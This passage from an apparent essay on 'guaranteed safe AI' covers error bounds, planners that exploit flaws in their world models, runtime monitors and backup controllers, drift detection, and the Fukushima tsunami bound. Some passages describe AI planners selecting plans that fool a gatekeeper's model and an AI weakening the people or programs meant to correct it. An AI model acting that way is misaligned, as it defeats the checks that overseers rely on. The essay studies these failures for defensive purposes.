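This was too high to meet the usual military safety margins. Several teams tried to design a controller that would meet them, and all failed. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement, though it went on to complete 374 test flights.

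The formula also shows how uncertainty about the model limits the controller. If the engineers had trusted their model only up to 20 radians per second, the smallest possible peak would have been about 3.0 instead of 1.7. A more cautious bound would have meant a more fragile controller or none at all. Better AI search could not have lowered that minimum, because the law applies to every linear controller. The remedies were to improve the hardware or the model, or to build a less unstable aircraft. Stein's rule of thumb is that the reliable range should be at least ten times the unstable growth rate.

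### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Instead of widening the bound, an engineer can prove what happens at every size of disturbance. For the tank,

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ |x(0)| + 2 × (largest |w| so far).

The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades, and the second is proportional to the disturbance. This is an example of input-to-state stability, a property that the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. The property only requires the second term to be zero when there is no disturbance and to increase with the disturbance's size, which doesn't ensure that a small violation does little harm. The harm is sure to be small if the second term is proportional to the disturbance, as it is here, and the multiplier is modest.

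With such a proof, the guarantee depends much less on one number, and the engineer no longer has to choose between 0.4 and 0.5 before starting it. If someone later finds that disturbances can reach 0.55, the same theorem gives a new limit of 1.1 on |x|. The unstable system can't have this property, because no controller with limited strength can hold it against arbitrarily large disturbances.

Even the tank's guarantee degrades gradually only when the error is in the disturbance bound. If the controller leaves a fraction 0.5 + d of each departure, with d between 0 and 0.5, the multiplier becomes 1/(0.5 − d). It is 2 when d is 0, 10 when d is 0.4, and 100 when d is 0.49. At d = 0.5, there is no limit. A complete guarantee therefore needs a bound on the model error as well as the proportional term. *Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection* (2024) combines the two in a theorem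 that limits the ratio between the disturbance and its effect on the state, provided the model error satisfies a small-gain condition.

The same idea applies to safety certificates that a neural network learns. A common kind of certificate is a function V that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. Suppose a verifier proves that, without disturbances, the controller at least halves V at each step, and that V has a slope of at most L. A disturbance w can then add at most L|w|, so

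V(next state) ≤ 0.5V(current state) + L|w|.

In the long run, V stays below about 2L times the largest disturbance. So a learned certificate with a known limit on its slope gives a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the disturbance, with almost no extra work. But verifiers usually check a neural network only within a limited region, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it. If a verifier had checked the tank's certificate only for |x| ≤ 1.5, the guarantee would cover only disturbances up to 0.75.

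### AI deployments that could fail abruptly

Some wrong bounds in AI systems would do limited damage. The unrecorded hotel fee in the travel-booking example costs the family only the amount of the fee. An AI deployment is more like the unstable system if its errors compound and people have limited means of correcting them.

Electricity grids fit this description, even though defenders of guaranteed safe AI recommend them as a suitable domain. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may overload and switch off in turn. Reserve plants can add only so much power, and only so fast. An AI controller is attractive partly because it could run the grid with smaller reserves. But with less reserve power to cover a shortfall, a smaller error in the bound on demand could start a blackout.

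Self-copying software is another plausible case, whether an AI wrote it or the software is itself an AI. Suppose the number of infected computers grows by half each day, and security teams can clean 1,000 a day. An outbreak of 1,900 computers shrinks to 1,850 the next day, while one of 2,100 grows to 2,150 and keeps growing. A pathogen that gets past a DNA-screening system could behave the same way once infections exceed what hospitals and contact tracers can handle. An AI that can weaken the people or programs meant to correct it is even more dangerous, because its actions lower the threshold above which the harm outgrows the response.

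The earlier formula, δ + ε, therefore overstates the risk mainly where failure is graceful. Where failure is abrupt, a violation is much more likely to end in disaster, so ε needs far stronger evidence. Developers can also keep such a system well inside its threshold, for instance by disconnecting infected networks when 500 computers are affected rather than at 1,900. Operators shouldn't be able to switch off this limit the way operators at Chernobyl switched off the safety circuits.

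## Does a bound survive an AI that searches for plans?

A bound can be right about nearly every plan and still fail for the plan an AI picks. A planning AI compares many plans and chooses the one its world model rates highest. Some plans get high ratings because they are good, and others because the model is wrong about them. A longer search therefore has more chances to find the model's mistakes, even if nobody intends it to.

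Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits an error in the model, and such plans always score highest. A plan drawn at random exploits the error 0.1% of the time. If the AI draws 1,000 plans and picks the best, the chance that it picks one of these is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 10,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99%. The model is the same in each case, and it would still be right 99.9% of the time in a test on random plans.

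### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because the analyst is more likely to pick an option whose value was overestimated.

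If every plan is worth exactly zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages 0.85, the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the highest of a million about 4.9. The disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values are far apart, because the best plan then tends to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this in 2007 because of an error in their simulation, but the pattern remained.

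Uneven errors make the problem worse. If the errors are five times as large for 10 of the 1,000 plans, the search picks one of those 10 about 95% of the time. A wide search therefore tends to choose plans from the situations the model represents worst.

The remedy, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayesian methods to move each estimate towards the average value the analyst expected beforehand. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst should halve each estimate's distance from that average. The chosen plan is then worth its adjusted estimate on average, however many plans the analyst compared. But this works only if the analyst knows how large the errors are. If one plan's error has a standard deviation of 5, the analyst should divide that plan's distance by 26, but an analyst who didn't know this would still halve it.

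### Average bounds and bounds for every plan

A bound on average error limits the chance of a bad plan when plans come from some distribution p, such as the one behind the test data. An AI picks plans with different probabilities, q. If no plan is more than β times as likely under q as under p, then

P(bad plan under q) ≤ β × P(bad plan under p).

Picking the best of N random plans makes any particular plan at most N times as likely, so β is at most N. To keep the risk at one in a million while choosing among 1,000 plans, the engineer needs an original bound of one in a billion, which is far lower than testing can confirm. β may also have no useful limit, because an AI that knows things about the world that the gatekeeper's model leaves out could aim for an error directly, without comparing a billion plans.

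A bound that holds for every plan has no such multiplier. The proposed sources of bounds differ in whether they provide one:

| Source of the bound | Does it hold for every plan? |
|---|---|
| Experts | Yes, if their model allows every real behaviour, but not if they only judged what is usual |
| Physical law and design | Yes, if plans affect the system only in ways that the model includes |
| Bayesian, highest harm estimate among plausible theories | Yes, with a stated probability, if the true theory is on the list |
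| Bayesian, average over theories | No, it corrects for selection only on average, and only if the prior is right |
| System identification with error limits | Yes, if the assumed limits on noise and on the unknown function hold |
| Conformal prediction | No, it holds on average for cases like those in the calibration data |
| Scenario approach | It covers the engineer's choice of design, if that choice doesn't change the conditions sampled |

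An AI that searches for plans can still defeat the bounds marked "yes" if it finds a case where their conditions fail. For example, the seL4 proofs covered every program that used the modelled channels, but a program could still leak secrets through timing, which the proofs did not model.

### Planners that exploit their world models

Researchers have already seen this problem in learned world models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) cites a 2019 case in which a planner's true results got worse the longer it searched, while its predicted results stayed good. The paper then measures how often this happens with current models that predict what a camera will see after a series of actions.

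A standard planner draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats the process, usually for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms:

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
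| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The plans kept improving by the model's measure over the standard 30 rounds, but the agent's true distance from the goal began to grow after round 11.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always do this much damage.

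In the door task, the cause was a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far per action as it did in the images. The model learned both versions and still had a normal error score on validation data, but the planner found plans that exploited the contradiction. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. Better average accuracy did not help in a different task, where a technical fix cut the validation error by about four-fifths but the share of solved problems that the planner lost rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

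A monitor that used only the model's predictions would have missed most of the bad plans. The predicted cost distinguished failures from successes hardly better than chance, and other warning scores did little better. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the losses in the door task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference in a robot arm task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. An engineer who verifies a model for each individual action therefore can't assume it is reliable for every plan.

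The most effective repair that left the model unchanged used a small second network. The network inferred from the predicted scenes how far the actions must have moved things, and the planner penalised plans that didn't match this estimate. In the door task, this raised success to 76% and cut the losses to 10%. The improvement is large and takes little computing time, but it doesn't bound the remaining errors. The repair also brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

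Other recent evidence is mixed. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the effort spent on a single decision in a block-pushing task. The robot succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases with 4, 8 and 12 rounds of plan improvement, respectively. Failures had lower predicted costs than successes, but all the changes in outcome came from one scene, so this is weak evidence that more planning hurts. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its own results, but a planner that combined gradient-based search with sampling was not clearly worse than one that only sampled.

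Designers can also restrict the search or improve the model in the regions the search reaches. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's search close to its usual actions, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on the trajectories the planner produces. This corrects the errors one search has found, but the next search may find others.

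All these experiments took place in small simulated worlds, and most of the failures only meant that a robot missed its goal. Replanning often helped. The agent in the door task succeeded 88% of the time when it could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds. But replanning helps only where a failed plan does no lasting harm.

### Correcting for the designer's own choices

Statisticians can sometimes correct a bound for selection, because a system's designers know how it selects. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) covers protein design, in which engineers train a model on measured proteins and use it to propose better ones. The proposed proteins are not exchangeable with the measured ones, so ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee.

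Their method weights each past error by w, the probability of that protein under the design process divided by its probability in the original data. If the design process favours a type of protein, errors on that type count for more. The full method also accounts for the design process depending on the same data.

In a simpler version, the engineers set some data aside for calibration. If the weights in those data average 1, a finite bound with miss rate α requires

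n ≥ w(1/α − 1),

where w is the new protein's weight. Without selection, w is 1 and this is the usual minimum for conformal prediction. For a 1% miss rate, that means 99 measurements. If the AI is 1,000 times as likely to propose the new protein as the original process was, it means 99,000. For a miss rate of one in a million, it means about a billion.

The correction works only if the engineers know enough about the selection:

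- They must know, or be able to estimate well, how likely the original process was to produce each input.
- They must know the same for the AI's selection process.
- The AI must not choose anything that the original process could never have produced.
- The relation between an input and its outcome must stay the same.

Protein engineers can often meet these conditions, because they choose the design process themselves and nature determines how bright a given protein is. In tests on fluorescent proteins, the intervals met their 90% target without exceeding it by much. But they widened as the design process favoured high predictions more strongly, and when training data were scarce, many covered the whole range of possible brightness. In an experiment on the shell of a virus used for gene therapy, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite when the process favoured high predictions most strongly.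 These infinite intervals correctly indicate that the data no longer support a useful bound.

A planning AI also selects repeatedly, using what it learned from earlier choices, so the distribution of its data keeps changing. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a valid conformal bound exists for any process with a known joint probability density. Computing it generally means considering every order in which the data could have arrived, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders for just 20 past readings and one new one. If the AI chooses only the inputs, the unknown relation between inputs and outcomes cancels out, and a calculation based on the last few rounds is a good approximation. In protein design, this approximation kept coverage on target for ten rounds while simpler methods fell below it, though some intervals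 were again infinite.

Using such intervals to decide how the AI should select creates another dependence and voids the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits β instead. The method starts with a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose risk is already acceptable, and uses data from that policy to decide how much more likely a new policy may make any action. In a test on designing protein-like sequences, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the constraints without this control. The control could hold that rate near a chosen limit, but performance was best with limits above 60%, which would be far too high for safety. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change.

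The condition about the AI's selection process would probably be hard to meet in a gatekeeper for an advanced AI. A developer can read the probability that a language model gives to each word, but hardly anyone could calculate the probability of a plan found through hours of search with outside tools. The plans most worth checking may also be ones that the safe policy would never have produced, and the data contain no evidence about those.

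### Predictions that change the outcome

The requirement that inputs and outcomes keep the same relation fails when people respond to a prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target. A forecast of a bank failure can cause one by making customers withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can prevent it by making drivers avoid the road.

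Suppose a grid operator publishes a forecast of evening demand, and people put off charging their cars when the forecast is high. Demand in megawatts is

demand = 150 − 0.5 × forecast.

A forecast of 80 produces a demand of 110. If the operator uses each result as the next forecast, demand becomes 95, then 102.5, and approaches 100. A forecast of 100 is correct even after people respond to it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability and work out when repeated retraining reaches it. But if people respond more strongly, so that demand is 220 − 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of 90 leads to successive demands of 112, 85.6 and 117.3, and the error grows by a fifth each time. A bound calibrated before the operator began publishing forecasts would not account for people's responses to them.

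Weighting the data can't fully fix the bound, because it corrects only for changes in which cases arise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also allows for deployment changing the outcomes in those cases. A small error is also less reassuring when predictions change outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning how people behave from steering them towards what was predicted. Either can make predictions accurate, and an error bound doesn't show which did.

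### People who adapt

People also respond to what an AI does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The system predicted the pedestrian's path without allowing for this reaction, and conformal prediction supplied a margin that should have contained the true path 90% of the time. But the pedestrian's behaviour changed when the car's plan did, so a margin calibrated only once contained almost none of the paths. Recalibrating after each change also gave coverage near zero at first, because each new margin was based on behaviour under the previous plan.

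Their repair adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

new margin = measured margin + b × size of the change,

where b limits how strongly the pedestrian can react. If the measured margin is 0.5 metres, the car will change its speed by 1 metre per second, and b is 0.3 metres for each metre per second, the new margin is 0.8 metres. This kept coverage on target in every round. In a second simulation, with drones trained to avoid collisions, the others reacted so little that even the uncorrected methods had no collisions.

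*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which repeated recalibration stabilizes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some other methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, so they give no guarantee for a pedestrian who meets the car in the first week.

The limit b is another bound that somebody has to justify. Experiments could give a reasonable value for pedestrians near a slow car, but a small b is implausible for attackers, because a slight change to a filter can make them switch to a completely different technique.

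### What the defenders' answer costs

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they want a sound overapproximation, a model that covers every plan by definition. This is a good answer where such a model is available. For example, if at most 5 kilowatts can enter or leave the storage tank by any route, no heater schedule can exceed that limit, however an AI found it.

A bound based on a fixed limit needs extra margin. For robots working near people, the standard limit of 2 metres per second on human movement gave much larger regions than conformal prediction did, but it doesn't depend on the robot repeating its past movements. It fails only if somebody moves faster, which might happen if the robot startles them.

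*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also restricts the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone. The restriction is sensible, since a system with that ability could find effects outside any current model, but somebody would have to establish that a given AI lacks it.

The essay's other answer is to limit the AI's choice among acceptable solutions. The formula with β shows how much this could help. If the AI can choose among k solutions, each with a probability of at most ε of exploiting a model error, the chance that it picks one that does is at most kε. Selection can therefore raise the risk up to a thousandfold when there are 1,000 acceptable solutions, but not at all when there is only one. A task with many acceptable solutions needs a much smaller ε.

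Proving that a solution is unique also doesn't stop the verifier from selecting plans that pass only because of errors in the model. Suppose that for some hard problem, one plan in a million works, and one in 1,000 only appears to work because of such an error. If the verifier accepts both kinds, about 99.9% of the plans that pass are bad. If only one plan passes, the AI can't abuse a choice between plans, but that plan may still be one that passes because of an error. The danger is greatest for problems that people have failed to solve, because real solutions are rare and an error in the model can easily look like a breakthrough.

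## Can bounds be kept current while the system runs?

A correct bound can become wrong after the theorem is proved. Limescale builds up on the tank's heater, people learn how an AI system behaves and adapt to it, and attackers change their methods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three remedies. The first is a runtime monitor that compares live observations with the world model. The second is a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over if the observations and the model disagree. The third is the expiring guarantee described earlier, under which the system stops or enters a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again.

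Suppose the tank's largest disturbance is 0.4 and wear could raise it by at most 0.01 a month. The proof works for any bound up to 0.5, so the engineer could approve the controller for ten months and inspect the equipment before renewing. The 0.01 limit is also an assumed bound, but each inspection tests it. The system must also be safe to stop when its approval expires, and a country can't switch off its electricity grid.

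### Two controllers and a switch

The black-box simplex design described earlier is a variant of the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s. In the original, a decision module switches from an unverified advanced controller to a verified backup if the advanced controller might soon make the system unsafe. It has to switch early enough for the backup to recover, because a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't crashed but can no longer stop. The designers therefore have to prove in advance which states the backup can recover from, and this is difficult for complicated machines.

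Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the backup. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.) Their version repeats four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a plan that ends somewhere the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside.
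3. The decision module checks the whole plan against the model, for every permitted disturbance.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

If the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even if neither controller is trustworthy, because the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan.

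In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. Two of them collided when controlled by neural networks designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With the black-box design, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, checking a plan against small disturbances at every step took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

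As in the tank example, the check still depends on the disturbance bound, so the design protects against a bad controller but not against an incorrect bound. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this dependence a heavy burden, because conventional control theory also needs an accurate model.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Detecting a bad bound requires comparing the model with what happens. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives that comparison from the model used in the safety proof. A theorem prover turns the model into arithmetic that a computer can quickly use to check whether the model allows the change from one observation to the next. The prover also proves that if the check passes, the original safety theorem applies to what the system just did.

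Their example is a controller that fills a water tank. It chooses a new flow at least every T seconds, and the flow must not exceed

(maximum level − current level) / T,

so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. The derived monitor checks that the flow obeyed this limit, that the level changed by the flow multiplied by the time, and that no more than T seconds passed. An engineer writing the monitor by hand could easily forget the check on time, but a slow computer invalidates the proof just as a leaking pipe does.

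ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A model monitor checks whether the latest observed change fits the model.
- A controller monitor checks whether the proof covers the action the controller is about to take.
- A prediction monitor checks whether any deviation within a stated limit could make the system unsafe before the next check.

A simpler monitor would check only whether the system is still safe, but by the time it raised an alarm, the water would be on the floor. In the storage tank from earlier sections, the engineer can calculate each disturbance from two readings:

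w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5x(t).

If x goes from 0.2 to 0.7, the disturbance was 0.6, which violates the assumption |w| ≤ 0.4. The tank is still well within its limit of 1, so the engineer learns this before any harm occurs.

Suppose the alarm then starts a stronger backup that removes the whole departure at each step. The advantage depends on how soon the backup starts. In the worst case, x is at 0.8 when the first excessive disturbance arrives, and further disturbances of the same size follow in the same direction:

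| Extra steps before the backup acts | Largest disturbance the tank can survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| No backup | 0.50 |

An immediate switch raises the tolerable disturbance by a fifth, but a delay of two steps removes most of that gain. Even with no delay, a single disturbance of 0.7 could take x to 1.1 before the backup could act. Mitsch and Platzer make the general point that a safe fallback requires some limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor can still trigger an early attempt to reduce the damage, but nobody can guarantee that it will work.

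The monitor must also allow for sensor error. If each temperature reading can be off by up to 0.05, the calculated disturbance can be off by up to 0.075. To catch every case where |w| exceeds 0.4, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the calculated value exceeds 0.325, so some alarms will be false. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

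### Why a guarantee would need a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds asked why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring. The reason is that the guarantee is conditional: the proof shows that the tank is safe if |w| never exceeds 0.4, and the monitor checks whether |w| has stayed within that limit. Nobody has an unconditional safety proof for a physical system.

Monitoring changes the formula for risk. Let μ be the chance that the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm when a bound fails. If false alarms do no harm themselves, then

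P(harm) ≤ δ + με.

If ε is one in 1,000 and μ is one in 100, the second term falls to one in 100,000. This is a large improvement, but someone has to justify μ. Engineers can test a monitor by creating faults on purpose, but only faults they have thought of. If nobody imagined a failure when writing the model, the monitor may not measure it and the backup may not survive it.

Hatfield-Dodds's question is therefore a fair challenge to anyone who presents δ as the system's risk. If the system needs a monitor to be acceptably safe, evidence that the monitor and backup work is part of the guarantee.

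### Bounds that adjust themselves

A monitor could also replace a bound that has gone out of date. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple way to do this for conformal prediction, which loses its guarantee when new data stop resembling old data. The user chooses a target miss rate α, such as 0.1. At each step, the method computes an interval using a working value α(t), then observes whether the interval missed. It sets err(t) to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates the working value:

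α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working value settles only if about one interval in ten misses.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working value falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the value has to rise again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty, and the resulting miss brings the value back down. The working value therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far misses can outnumber their target. After T steps,

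|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the average may be off by as much as 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.002 after 100,000. In a test on stock prices, the method kept its coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of a version with a fixed working value repeatedly strayed far from 90%.

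This is a good method for a forecaster who can tolerate being wrong one time in ten. It doesn't protect against a single irreversible error, because it relies on misses to correct its intervals, so some have to occur. After an abrupt change, it could miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. Average coverage can also look excellent when the errors fall where they do the most harm. For example, a method that gave infinite intervals on nine days and an empty one on the tenth would meet the 90% target exactly.

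A much smaller target doesn't help. With a target of one in a million and the same step size, the permitted deviation would exceed the target for the first 200 million steps, or about 1,900 years at one step every five minutes.

### Betting that something has changed

Another approach is to keep the bound fixed and test continuously whether the data still come from the same source. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use conformal test martingales, which treat the test as a series of bets. Each new prediction error gets a rank between 0 and 1 among the errors so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. A bet on high ranks multiplies the gambler's money by

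1 + (rank − 0.5).

Such bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is then at most 1%. An alarm set to go off at £100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

Suppose a fault makes every new error rank at 0.75. The gambler's money grows by a quarter with each reading and passes £100 after 21 readings. The engineer could cut the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01% by raising the threshold to £10,000, and detection would then take 42 readings. Reducing false alarms always delays detection, but here a hundredfold reduction only doubles the time it takes.

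The delay before an alarm depends heavily on what the monitor measures. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wine, then gave them red wine. With the alarm set at £100, the median delay was 29 wines for a monitor that measured how unusual each wine's chemistry was. For monitors based on prediction errors, it ranged from 55 to 720 wines, depending on the model and the method of scoring errors. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), such tests are not much slower than the best possible methods that know the distributions before and after the change.

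A long quiet period delays detection, because the gambler slowly loses money and has to win it back after the change. In simulations reported in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026), an earlier detector's median delay was 24 readings when the data changed immediately and 216 when the change came after 4,000 normal readings.

Their solution divides the initial £1 among gamblers who start at different times. Each keeps their share in cash until their turn, so those who start just after the change have lost nothing. In a test with photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new detector had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier one. But they prove that the delay must still grow somewhat for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

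*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for medical and other predictions that adapts to mild changes, such as a hospital seeing more young patients whose risks are easy to predict. It raises an alarm if the relation between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, or if the new patients are too different from the old ones. On three datasets, it detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked how often the predictions missed. However, the monitor needs data on what happened to each patient, and in practice that data often arrives late or not at all.

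Rare failures are far harder to monitor. Suppose a disturbance exceeds its bound on 1% of steps and the rate doubles to 2%. Even an ideal gambler who knew both rates would need about 1,200 readings after the change to reach £100. If the rate doubles from one in a million to two in a million, the gambler would need about 12 million readings, or 113 years of the tank's log. Counting failures therefore takes too long to validate a very small bound or keep it current.

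### Enough time to recover

For a monitor and backup to prevent harm, the times have to satisfy

time to detect + time to switch < time to reach an unrecoverable state.

A disturbance of 0.6 can take the tank past its limit in three steps, or 15 minutes. A delay of 51 readings is more than four hours, so statistical tests are too slow for a sudden fault in the tank, though they suit slow changes such as limescale. The direct check on |w| needs only one reading, because a single disturbance above 0.4 disproves a hard limit. This is an advantage over probabilistic limits, which a single exceedance doesn't disprove.

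The time available can be hard to know in advance. In the earlier example of self-copying software, infections grow by half each day and security teams can clean 1,000 computers a day. Once more than 2,000 are infected, the teams can't catch up. An outbreak that starts with 100 computers passes that threshold on the eighth day if nobody intervenes. If infections double each day instead, the threshold falls to 1,000 computers, and the outbreak passes it on the fourth day. Underestimating the growth rate in this way would leave the teams about half the time they expected.

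Irreversible harms, such as the release of a virus, leave no time to react, so the system has to check the bound before it acts. A monitor that watches for the consequences can only protect people who have not yet been harmed.

### The Fukushima tsunami

People can also leave a bound unchanged despite good evidence against it. When the Japanese utility TEPCO planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it assumed that a tsunami would reach at most 3.1 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

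In 2008 TEPCO calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima like the one behind the 1896 Meiji Sanriku tsunami could produce a wave up to 15.7 metres high. Another calculation gave 8.7 to 9.2 metres, according to Japanese press reports reposted on a blog as *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO did not strengthen the plant's defences in response to either result. Junichi Matsumoto, a TEPCO manager, later said the company had regarded the figures as the product of "an extreme simulation" and saw no need to act on them.

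TEPCO discussed new estimates with the nuclear safety agency on 7 March 2011 and planned to present a revised assessment that October. The tsunami came four days after the meeting. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* reports that the wave was 14 metres high and that the plant had prepared for 5.7 metres.

The plant's monitors and backup worked at first. Sensors detected the earthquake and shut down the reactors, and diesel generators started when the external power failed. But a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the wave flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment they relied on, and three reactor cores melted. The designers had put the backup where they expected no water, so it depended on the same bound as the rest of the plant.

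Synolakis and Kânoğlu note in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima hit the Onagawa nuclear plant further north, which survived with little damage. Onagawa stood on higher ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that TEPCO and the Japanese authorities knew of the risk at Fukushima but did not put adequate safeguards in place, according to Business Standard's *Japan under-estimated Fukushima tsunami risk*.

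The 2008 estimate was nearly three times the bound, and TEPCO didn't need to believe it fully to act. Watertight doors or a few generators on higher ground would have cost little compared with closing the plant. Still, companies receive many alarming calculations and most don't come true, so it is easy to judge TEPCO too harshly with hindsight. A better detector would not have helped, because the evidence had already reached the people who could change the bound.

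### Who would revise the bounds

Each bound needs an owner who keeps it up to date. For an AI that controls part of a power grid, the developer could own the bounds on the software's behaviour, and the grid operator could own those on demand and equipment. For a company that screens DNA orders, evidence about biology may come from a scientist with no connection to the company, so somebody also has to collect that evidence and decide which guarantees it affects.

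The power to withdraw a guarantee should probably belong to someone other than the system's owner. An owner who reports that a bound is wrong may have to stop a profitable system, and so has a strong incentive to delay by commissioning another study first. In aviation, regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX after its second crash. An AI regulator with similar powers would need access to the monitor's records so that it could act before an accident.

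Ammann's plan for ARIA's programme includes tools that would let teams of people and AI systems revise models and guarantees as they learn more. The tools would also store models and proofs with their version histories, so that people can trace what changed. But the plan leaves open which institutions could keep deployed systems accountable, a question on which ARIA invited research proposals. Mitsch and Platzer say that frequent alarms mean somebody should revise the model, but not who should do it or how soon.

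Owners and regulators could agree before deployment on how to respond to evidence against a bound. For the tank, one confirmed disturbance above 0.4 would end the guarantee immediately. A credible calculation that such a disturbance is possible would give the owner 30 days to refute it, add protection or stop the system. This rule would sometimes interrupt a safe system, and a longer deadline would reduce false alarms but allow more delay. At Fukushima, nearly three years passed between TEPCO's calculation and the tsunami.

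When a bound changes, an AI prover may be able to redo the proof within hours, or show that it no longer works. The slow part would then be deciding that the old bound is wrong, and a company can put off that decision as long as nobody else has the authority to make it.
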